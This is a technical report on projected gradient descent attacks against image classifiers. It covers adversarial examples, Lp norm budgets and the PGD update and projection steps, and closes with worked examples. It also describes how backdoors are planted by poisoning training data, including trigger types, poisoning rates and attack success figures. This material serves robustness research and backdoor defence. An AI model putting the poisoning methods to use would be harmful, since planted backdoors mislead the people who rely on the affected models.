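# Projected Gradient Descent Under an Lp Norm Budget, and Its Use Against Backdoors

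## Adversarial examples, backdoors and how both are measured

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding a small change to a machine learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. It takes repeated small steps, each in a direction that increases the model's error, and keeps the total change below a preset limit. Researchers first used it to attack image classifiers and to train classifiers that resist such attacks. Later work applied it to backdoors, which are faults deliberately planted in a model. PGD can test for a backdoor and help remove it. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, so this report uses images as its main example.

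### Classifiers, loss and two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability. In a neural network, this function is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple non-linear function. The symbol θ stands for all the weights and constants.

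The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the model's answer on x is from the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over a set of labelled examples.

To make that adjustment, which lowers the loss, training needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. This gradient is a list with one number per weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases while the input stays fixed. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, using the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient, written ∇ₓL, has one number per pixel value, and a large positive number means that brightening that pixel slightly would raise the loss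 a lot. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes both gradients efficiently.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model misclassifies it. If the original input is x, the change is the perturbation, δ, and the altered input is x + δ. The limit on the size of δ is the budget or radius, ρ. Of the several ways to measure that size, the L∞ norm is the one that matters for the early history. It is the largest change to any single pixel value.

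An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute ∇ₓL exactly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may have to train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the target. Someone who checks a model for faults and holds its weights has white-box access.

Two groups described the weakness in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. The attacker had to stay within a maximum distance of the original file, and whenever a step went too far, the algorithm projected the point back onto the boundary of the permitted region, so the method already contained most of PGD. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues,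 2013) found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named adversarial examples. The search used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that found adversarial examples reliably but slowly. On some datasets people could not see the difference between the altered images and the originals, and the same altered image often fooled networks with different architectures or training data.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

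x′ = x + ρ · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ρ in the direction that raises the loss. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class t uses the loss for t and reverses the step. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this update as x′ = x − ρ · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)). The reversed form suits backdoors because the attacker has a particular class in mind.

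Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why this one crude step works. If the model has weights w and output w·x, adding δ = ρ · sign(w) shifts the output by ρmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The shift therefore grows with image size even when the limit on each pixel stays the same. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ρ = 0.03 and m = 0.1 the output moves by about 9, although each value contributes only 0.003 on average. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train.

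In an early test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues set ρ to 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read. A simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A stronger network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear over the whole distance ρ, but in a deep network it often isn't. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Kurakin and colleagues got better results by replacing the single large step with K smaller steps of size α and clipping the result to the same budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues identified this multi-step attack as essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation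 under constraints. They ran it from many random starting points and made it the inner part of a min-max training problem. The attack increases the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name "descent" has stuck because the procedure is equivalent to descent on the negative of the loss.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that a trigger activates. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The trigger is a pattern in the input or a transformation of the input. When it is present, a backdoored classifier outputs a class called the target label.

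*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who lacks the hardware to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The user fixes the architecture and tests the trained network on images that the trainer has never had. A dishonest trainer would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first network's output. The fixed architecture prevents this, so one set of weights must both classify clean images and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues achieved this by poisoning the training data. They copied some training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed the labels to suit the attack and trained as usual.

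Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of an MNIST digit. They tried all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. Error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the attacker's chosen label. Testing on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor in any of these models. A backdoored classifier of American road signs labeled more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker the size of a Post-it note. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck to it.

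The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, and it can be tiny. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), adding about 50 poisoned images to some 600,000 clean ones was enough to plant a backdoor in a face recognition system, and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, used rates from 0.1% to 10%.

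Some papers report the altered images as a share of the target class rather than of the whole training set. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) altered only images that already belonged to the target class and left every label correct, so that nobody inspecting the data would find a mislabelled image. This requires altering more images. On MNIST, the attack weakened quickly once they altered less than 20% of the target class, which is roughly 2% of the whole training set because the ten digits are about equally common.

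### How the two threats differ, and where they meet

The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) separates evasion, which manipulates inputs to a trained model, from poisoning, which corrupts training and includes backdoors. An adversarial example exploits an unintended weakness in the model. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker usually computes a new perturbation for each image, using gradients from the model or a substitute. A backdoor attacker puts in the effort during training and afterwards needs only the trigger, which may be an ordinary sticker. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because recognising a particular feature and treating it specially is part of what a neural network is for.

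Adversarial examples and backdoors overlap. Models without a backdoor also have universal perturbations, each of which fools the model on many different images and so acts much like a trigger, though nobody planted it. A triggered image is a correctly classified image plus a change that makes the model err. If that change fits within the budget, the triggered image is an adversarial example for the backdoored model, and a search for adversarial examples could in principle find it. PGD is used against backdoors for this reason, and its success depends partly on what the trigger looks like.

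### The triggers that recur

Seven attacks recur in experiments on backdoor defence. The last two columns of the table follow the classification by Wu and colleagues.

| Attack | Trigger | Same for every image? | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small patch, such as a bright square in a corner | Yes | Yes |
| Blended | A second picture, laid faintly over the whole image | Yes | Yes |
| SIG | A faint sinusoidal wave of brightness | Yes | Yes |
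| LF | A smooth pattern without high spatial frequencies | Yes | Yes |
| SSBA | A hidden message that an encoder network writes into the image | No | No |
| Input-Aware | A visible pattern specific to each image | No | Yes |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the whole image | No | No |

The Blended trigger is only loosely additive. Chen and colleagues define the Blended image as a·k + (1 − a)·x, where x is the original image, k is the overlaid picture and a is the blend ratio. The change to the image is therefore a·(k − x), which varies somewhat with x even though k does not. The change made by a patch also varies with the image, because the patch covers the pixels beneath it. SIG is strictly additive because Barni and colleagues add Δ·sin(2πjf/m) to every pixel in column j of an image with m columns, where Δ sets the strength of the wave and f its frequency.

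In both attacks, the attacker can use a stronger trigger at test time than in the training data, so a defender can't reliably infer the trigger's strength from the poisoned data. Chen and colleagues prefer a small blend ratio for poisoning, because a person might inspect the images, and a larger one afterwards, because success rises with the ratio. Barni and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, using a brightness ramp instead of the wave. With the digit 4 as the target and 30% of that class poisoned at strength 30, the attack succeeded on 67% of test digits at strength 30 and on 90% at strength 80.

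Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) introduced the LF trigger in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. They split images into spatial frequencies and found that existing triggers left strong traces at high frequencies, where natural images have little content. A detector that used these traces caught 98.5% of triggered images. Smoothing the existing triggers with a filter made them too weak to work well, so they optimised a smooth pattern from scratch.

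SSBA is defined by its use of a different trigger for each image, as reflected in the title *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020). Papers do not always agree on which attacks are sample-specific. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also includes LF in this category, while Wu and colleagues list LF as using one pattern for all images, although the two papers share several authors.

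### Measures of success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. The count should leave out images that already belong to the target class, as in Wei and colleagues' formal definition. The exact criterion varies between papers. Chen and colleagues, for example, also required the model to give the target label a probability above 0.85.

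A network without a backdoor can still have an ASR slightly above zero. The standard network that Wu and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 93.65% accuracy. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign any given label to about 0.7% of the images from other classes, even without a trigger.

Robust accuracy has two meanings. In work on adversarial examples, it is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack such as PGD has perturbed them within the budget. The 89.4% error rate under FGSM, for instance, is a robust accuracy of 10.6% against that attack. Wu and colleagues use the term for the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so below, "robust accuracy" refers to the first and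 R-Acc, Wu and colleagues' abbreviation, refers to the second.

ASR and R-Acc add up to at most 1. The sum is often lower because a repaired model may assign a triggered image to a third class, since breaking the trigger's link to the target label is easier than restoring the correct label. Wu and colleagues found that the gap between the sum and 1 was smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

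Many papers on repair also report a defence effectiveness rate (DER), which combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A repair that cuts ASR from 99% to 4% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91% has a DER of 0.965. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, not 0. A defence that makes a ten-class model predict the same non-target class for every input would score about 0.58, so DER is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

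### Notation

In this report, δ, ρ, α and K each have one meaning throughout, although the papers use these letters and ε in conflicting ways. The letter ε is the most likely to mislead because it is the budget in most papers on attacks, while Wei and colleagues use it for the perturbation itself.

| Letter | Meaning here | Conflicting uses |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The perturbation | Goodfellow and colleagues write η for it; Wei and colleagues write ε |
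| ρ | The budget, or radius | Mądry and colleagues write ε for it and use ρ(θ) for the average worst-case loss |
| α | The step size | The blend ratio in Chen and colleagues; the poisoned share of the target class in Barni and colleagues; a weight in the training loss in Goodfellow and colleagues |
| K | The number of steps | The number of classes in Wei and colleagues |

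## The budget: what each Lp norm allows at a given radius

The budget ρ limits a perturbation δ only when paired with a norm, which is a rule for measuring size. For a 32-by-32 colour image from CIFAR-10, δ is a list of n = 3,072 changes, and each norm reduces that list to one number in a different way.

### The norms and their balls

For any p of at least 1, the Lp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

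With p = 1, the Lp norm of δ is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change accounts for more of the total. The limit as p goes to infinity is the L∞ norm, which is the size of the largest change. Attack papers also use L0, the number of values that change at all. L0 is not a norm, because doubling every change would double a norm but does not alter the count.

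*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) defines the norm ball as the set of all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ρ. The altered image x + δ must also be valid, with every value between 0 and 1.

If an image had only two values, the L∞ ball would be a square, the L2 ball a disc and the L1 ball a square standing on one corner. At a corner of the L∞ ball, every value has changed by exactly ρ, and FGSM normally reaches such a corner in one step. At a corner of the L1 ball, only one value has changed, by ρ. The L2 ball has no corners and extends equally far in every direction.

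At the usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, each color value may move by up to about 3% of its range, which looks like faint noise over the whole picture. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets one value move by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3/255. An L1 budget of 12 can turn four black pixels white or, spread evenly, move every value by only 1/255.

### Converting between norms

Two standard inequalities, which *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses to carry its results from one norm to another, link the sizes of a single perturbation:

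‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂

The three norms are equal when only one value changes, and they differ most when every value changes by the same amount. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55.4, so an L∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.0314, allows an L2 norm of up to 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) show that for p ≥ 2, the longest L2 length inside an Lp ball of radius ρ in n dimensions is ρ · n^(1/2 − 1/p). At ρ = 8/255, this is 0.23 for p = 4 and 1.35 for p = 32. The CIFAR-10 models they trained at this radius were less resistant to L∞ attacks when p was lower, which must be partly because the ball was smaller.

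The table shows the most that each common CIFAR-10 budget allows in the other norms.

| Budget | Largest single change | Largest L2 length | Largest L1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ρ = 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L1, ρ = 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

The last row depends on the pixel range. No value can change by more than 1, so the largest possible L2 norm is √12, reached when twelve values each change by 1. None of the three balls contains another, so a model could resist every perturbation in one and still fail in the other two.

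The harm a budget permits also depends on the model. To first order, δ changes the loss by its dot product with the gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the largest possible value of this product from the dual norm. It is ρ times the gradient's L1 norm for the L∞ ball, its L2 norm for the L2 ball, and its largest absolute entry for the L1 ball.

If all 3,072 gradient entries have size 0.1, the budgets in the table raise the loss by about 9.6 (L∞), 2.8 (L2) and 1.2 (L1). If the same total is concentrated in only twelve entries of 25.6 each, the L∞ figure is still 9.6, but the L2 figure rises to 44 and the L1 figure to 307. The linear approximation would fail long before the loss rose that much, but a model that depends heavily on a few pixels is still much more exposed to L1 and L2 attacks than to L∞ ones.

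### The radii in common use

| Dataset | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3 | 40 |

These numbers are conventions. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set of perturbations that captured visual similarity, and they used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The L2 and L1 radii for MNIST come from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, and Maini and colleagues kept them. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the radii in the other two rows as references for AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, but they call testing at one such radius arbitrary.

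The MNIST radius is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 radius because MNIST digits tolerate more noise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) reports that people can often still read a digit under L∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The radii also aren't equivalent across norms. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so the L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 length of up to about 6.1, twice the L2 budget.

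### Why the radius comes first

A claim of robustness needs a stated p and ρ before anyone attacks the model. Carlini and colleagues argue that without them, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one would. They give the example of a defence claimed to resist L2 perturbations up to 1.5. Finding adversarial examples with an L∞ norm below 0.1 would be useful but would not break this defence, because on CIFAR-10 such a perturbation can have an L2 norm of 5.5.

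If the radius is too small, the test leaves out attacks that would work, because a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at a radius of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just above 0.3, perhaps because its first layer had learned to cut off small pixel values at a threshold suited to that radius.

If the radius is too large, the ball contains images whose true class has changed. Mądry and colleagues remark that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, because every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey. All images then look the same, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Their remark concerned a paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM, which was too weak to find the grey image.

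A radius can be too large well before it lets an attacker turn every image grey. Carlini and colleagues note that for the median MNIST digit, the nearest image with a different label is less than 9 away in L2. If two digits with different labels are 9 apart, the image halfway between them is 4.5 from each. A classifier can give that image only one label, so at a radius of 4.5 it must fail on one of the two digits. Mądry and colleagues looked at MNIST perturbations of L2 length 4.5 and judged them large enough to change the true digit.

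Between these extremes, the choice of radius still affects which model looks best. When Scionis and colleagues varied the radius of L2 attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 moved at least five places in the accuracy ranking. Under L∞ attacks on ImageNet, all ten defences moved at least two places. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the radius, which also shows whether an attack succeeds on every image once the radius is large enough, as it should.

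### The perceptual objection

Lp distance is a poor measure of what people notice. In the examples given by *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), a slight rotation of an image is hardly visible but can produce a large Lp distance because so many pixel values change. Removing a few important edges adds little distance but can change what people see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) treats closeness in Lp as neither necessary nor sufficient for visual similarity, and puts human judgement into the search for adversarial examples. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) built a database of human ratings of adversarial images and used it to test fifteen other measures that might replace the norms.

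Attackers may not care whether people notice a change. A malware author needs the program to keep working after the change, however large it is. The yellow note that activated the stop-sign backdoor was in plain view.

One alternative to an Lp norm is a learned distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits perturbations by LPIPS distance, which runs both images through a neural network and compares their normalised activations in each layer, using weights fitted to human judgements. LPIPS distances correlate well with those judgements, but because LPIPS relies on a neural network, it is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. In the experiments in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), imperceptible changes often reversed which of two images such a metric rated as closer to a reference.

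Carlini and colleagues concede most of the objection and call the Lp setting "highly limited". They defend it because it is exact, so two groups that attack a model at the same p and ρ measure the same thing. They also argue that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, although a model that withstands attacks inside the ball may still fail against them. This second argument seems right for attackers who can edit pixel values directly, since a small perturbation is one of their options, but it is less convincing for attackers who can only put a sticker on a road sign.

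### Whether robustness carries over

Maini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on images perturbed under one norm at a time, then attacked each model under all three norms. They also tried three ways of training on all the norms together. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if every attack in every norm failed on it.

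| Training | Clean | L∞, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| "Max" | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| "Avg" | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Robustness under one norm partly carries over to others. The L∞-trained model does nearly as well under L2 attacks as the L2-trained model, but it collapses under L1 attacks, which can change a few values completely. The L1 row gives little evidence about transfer because L1 training mostly failed. It produced a model that resisted PGD in L1 fairly well but failed against attacks that use only the predicted label.

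Tramèr and Boneh prove that in a simple setting, robustness to L∞ attacks unavoidably conflicts with robustness to L1 attacks. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals y, and n weak features are noisy with mean y·s, where s is proportional to 1/√n. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can barely change the average of the weak ones. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2s can reverse the mean of every weak feature but can barely change the strong one. An input labelled +1 after the L1 attack therefore has the same distribution as an input labelled −1 after the L∞ attack, because in both the strong feature is usually −1 and the weak features have mean s. No classifier can tell them apart, so its error averaged over the two attacks is at least 1/2. The theorem does not show that the conflict is also unavoidable for real images, which are far more complicated.

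### Training against several norms at once

The "max" and "avg" methods in the table come from Tramèr and Boneh. Both run a separate attack for each norm on every training image. "Max" trains on whichever result has the highest loss, and "avg" trains on all of them. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of norms.

On CIFAR-10, with radii of 4/255 for L∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for L1, the two single-norm models reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy, each against attacks in its own norm. A single model that matched both would score at most 66.2% against an attacker who picks the worse norm for each image. The "Max" model reached 61.1% against that attacker. On MNIST, with three norms, accuracy was only about 50%, partly because training had masked the models' gradients, which weakened the attack without making the models robust.

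Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker mix perturbations, using part of the budget on one type and the rest on another. They prove that, against linear classifiers, mixing two Lp norms is no stronger than using the better one alone. This nearly held for their CIFAR-10 network, where mixing lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts lowered another network's accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%.

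Maini and colleagues replaced the separate attacks with a single one, multi steepest descent. At each step it tries one move per norm, brings each result back into that norm's ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. This raised accuracy against all three norms from 40.6% to 47.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.1% to 58.4% on MNIST.

*S2O* (2026) adds a weight penalty to a later multi-norm method and reports the best accuracy so far against all three norms for two sets of CIFAR-10 radii. The first set is 2/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. An L∞ change of 2/255 has an L2 length of at most 0.43, so the L∞ ball lies entirely inside the L2 ball and adds nothing to the test. In the second set, with radii of 8/255, 1.5 and 12, the L2 ball does not contain the L∞ ball.

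Stronger attacks have lowered the older figures. At the reference radii, Scionis and colleagues tested published CIFAR-10 models, including one that Maini and colleagues had trained on all three norms.

| Training norm | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 66.7 | 62.7 | 7.8 |
| L2 | 44.0 | 77.1 | 43.6 |
| L1 | 35.7 | 62.2 | 51.7 |
| All three (Maini and colleagues) | 36.0 | 58.9 | 40.3 |

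Accuracy against all three norms together cannot exceed the lowest single figure, so for the last model it is at most 36.0%, well below the 47.0% that Maini and colleagues reported for their best model. Scionis and colleagues do not say which of the three training methods produced the model they tested, which may explain part of the gap. The L2 model beats the last model in every column, although it was not trained on L∞ or L1. The models differ in more than their norms, but improving training against a single norm can evidently help more than adding the other two.

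## How the search works: gradient step, projection and restart

For an image x with correct label y, PGD searches the norm ball for the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). The attacker chooses the norm, the radius ρ, the step size α, the number of steps K and the number of separate runs R.

### The algorithm

1. Draw a random δ from the norm ball, and clip x + δ so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
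2. Compute the gradient g = ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y) at the current altered image.
3. Add to δ a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm.
4. If δ now lies outside the ball, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest point inside.
5. Clip x + δ to the valid pixel range again.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the attack has taken K steps.
7. Start again from a new random δ, for R runs in all, and keep the best result.

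For the L∞ norm, steps 3 and 4 come to one line:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ρ, ρ)

Here clip replaces any entry below −ρ with −ρ and any entry above ρ with ρ. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe the search as repeated FGSM, with the image forced back into the permitted box after each step. The pixel clipping in step 5 cannot push δ out of the ball, because the original image is valid and clipping only moves a pixel back towards its original value.

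In the L∞ case, a random start draws each entry of δ uniformly between −ρ and ρ. The later steps are deterministic, so restarting from the same point would repeat the same path. The CleverHans attack library also lets the user start from x itself and calls that version the Basic Iterative Method, after the multi-step attack by Kurakin and colleagues.

In step 7, the "best" run is usually the one with the highest loss, but that run may not make the model err even when another does. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and one run leaves the classes with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while another leaves them with 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first run has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second makes the model err. A measurement of robust accuracy should therefore count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked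 small classifiers of clothing images three times per image and kept the worst case for each image.

### Ascent, descent and targets

The word "descent" is accurate only if PGD is described as minimizing the negative of the loss, and Cevher (2024) calls it incorrect in lecture slides. "Gradient" is also loose, because PGD under L∞ adds α·sign(g), whereas the textbook method adds α·g. Maini and colleagues use the more accurate name "projected steepest descent".

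The targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class t, so step 3 subtracts the gradient step instead of adding it, as in targeted FGSM. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) writes both versions as one update with a ± sign. Projection and clipping stay the same, and the attacker keeps the run with the lowest loss on t. The targeted loss falls only when t gains probability, while the untargeted loss rises whenever the correct class loses probability, whichever class gains it. Someone who suspects a backdoor but does not know its target label can run the targeted version once for each class.

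PGD is a short algorithm, but its results evidently depend on the code as well as the stated settings. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* runs a targeted attack on five CIFAR-10 images using three libraries' implementations, with the same radius, step size and number of steps. Two of them made the classifier label all five images "dog", while the third succeeded on only one. The tutorial does not explain the difference, and five images is a very small sample.

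### The steepest step under each norm

Adding a small change v to the current δ changes the loss by about g·v, the sum of the products gᵢvᵢ. The best step of size α is the v that maximizes g·v subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ α. The maximum is α times the dual norm of g, which is defined as the maximum of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ 1. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) states the result for any norm, but for minimizing a function rather than maximizing it. For the three norms in common use, the result can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

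Under L∞, each vᵢ can take any value between −α and α regardless of the others. The product gᵢvᵢ is largest when vᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size α, so the best step is α·sign(g). It gains α times the L1 norm of g (the sum of the |gᵢ|). *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) uses the same identity to show that sign descent is steepest descent under the L∞ norm.

Under L2, g·v is at most ‖g‖₂ · ‖v‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when v points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore α·g/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length α, and the gain is α‖g‖₂.

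Under L1, g·v is at most the largest |gᵢ| times the sum of the |vᵢ|, and that sum is at most α. The step reaches this bound by putting all of α on the value with the largest |gᵢ|. If several entries tie for largest, any split of α among them gives the same g·v.

| Norm | Best step of size α | First-order gain | Projection onto the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | α · sign(g) | α × sum of all \|gᵢ\| | Clip each entry to between −ρ and ρ |
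| L2 | α · g / ‖g‖₂ | α × Euclidean length of g | Rescale δ to length ρ if it is longer |
| L1 | α on the entry with the largest \|gᵢ\|, with the sign of gᵢ | α × largest \|gᵢ\| | Sort, then subtract a threshold |

Mehouachi and Jabari give one formula for every p of at least 2. With q chosen so that 1/p + 1/q = 1, and D standing for the Lq norm of g, each entry of the step is

vᵢ = α · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / D)^(q − 1)

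At p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula gives the normalised gradient. As p goes to infinity, q approaches 1 and the exponent approaches 0, so only the sign of each gradient component remains.

All these steps have size α, however small the gradient is. In general optimisation, steepest descent often multiplies the step by the gradient's dual norm, so steps shrink with the gradient. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) lists update rules of this kind. Such shrinking would slow an attack because, as Maini and colleagues note, gradients at the original images are usually too small for efficient progress. They are small partly because of the cross-entropy loss. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's score (the number that the network turns into a probability) has size 1 − p, where p is that class's probability. This is 5,000 times smaller at p = 0.9999 than at p = 0.5, so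 an attack that added α·g would barely move an image that the model classified correctly with high confidence.

Ignoring the gradient's size also has a drawback, because under L∞ a pixel that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it greatly. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed a version that uses the raw gradient. It outperformed ordinary PGD in various settings without extra computation. The sign step is still the usual choice. Mądry and colleagues chose it because it makes the step size easier to set.

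### Projection

The projection finds the point of the ball closest to δ in Euclidean distance, even when the ball is defined by another norm. For L∞, the constraint applies to each entry separately, so clipping each entry gives the closest point. For L2, the closest point lies on the line from δ to the centre, so the attack multiplies δ by ρ/‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ρ.

The L1 projection subtracts the same amount τ from the absolute value of every entry, sets any entry that would fall below zero to zero, and restores the signs. The work lies in finding the τ that makes the remaining absolute values add up to ρ. The algorithm that Maini and colleagues give for a δ outside the ball starts by sorting the absolute values from largest to smallest. It then finds the largest j for which the j-th value exceeds

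(sum of the j largest values − ρ) / j

and uses this quantity as τ. Take ρ = 0.1 and δ = (0.09, −0.05). The absolute values add up to 0.14, which is 0.04 too much. Taking 0.02 from each gives (0.07, −0.03). With δ = (0.12, −0.01), an equal split of the excess would take 0.015 from each, more than the second entry has. The second entry therefore becomes zero, τ is 0.02 and the result is (0.1, 0). This is why L1 attacks tend to produce sparse perturbations, in which most entries are zero.

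Projection never lengthens a step. All three balls are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points, and projecting two points onto a convex set cannot move them further apart. The current δ is already inside the ball, so the attack moves no further than the Euclidean length of the original step. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses this fact to show that one L2 step raises the loss by at most α‖g‖₂ + cα²/2, where c bounds how quickly the gradient changes. If the gradients along the path are small and c is not large, the attack makes little progress however many steps it takes.

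### Two steps by hand

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, both far enough from 0 and 1 that clipping has no effect. Let the gradient be (3, −1) everywhere, the radius 0.1 and the step size 0.06. The attack starts from a zero perturbation instead of a random one and takes two steps.

| | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ after step 1 | (0.06, −0.06) | (0.057, −0.019) | (0.06, 0) |
| δ after step 2, before projection | (0.12, −0.12) | (0.114, −0.038) | (0.12, 0) |
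| δ after projection | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.095, −0.032) | (0.1, 0) |
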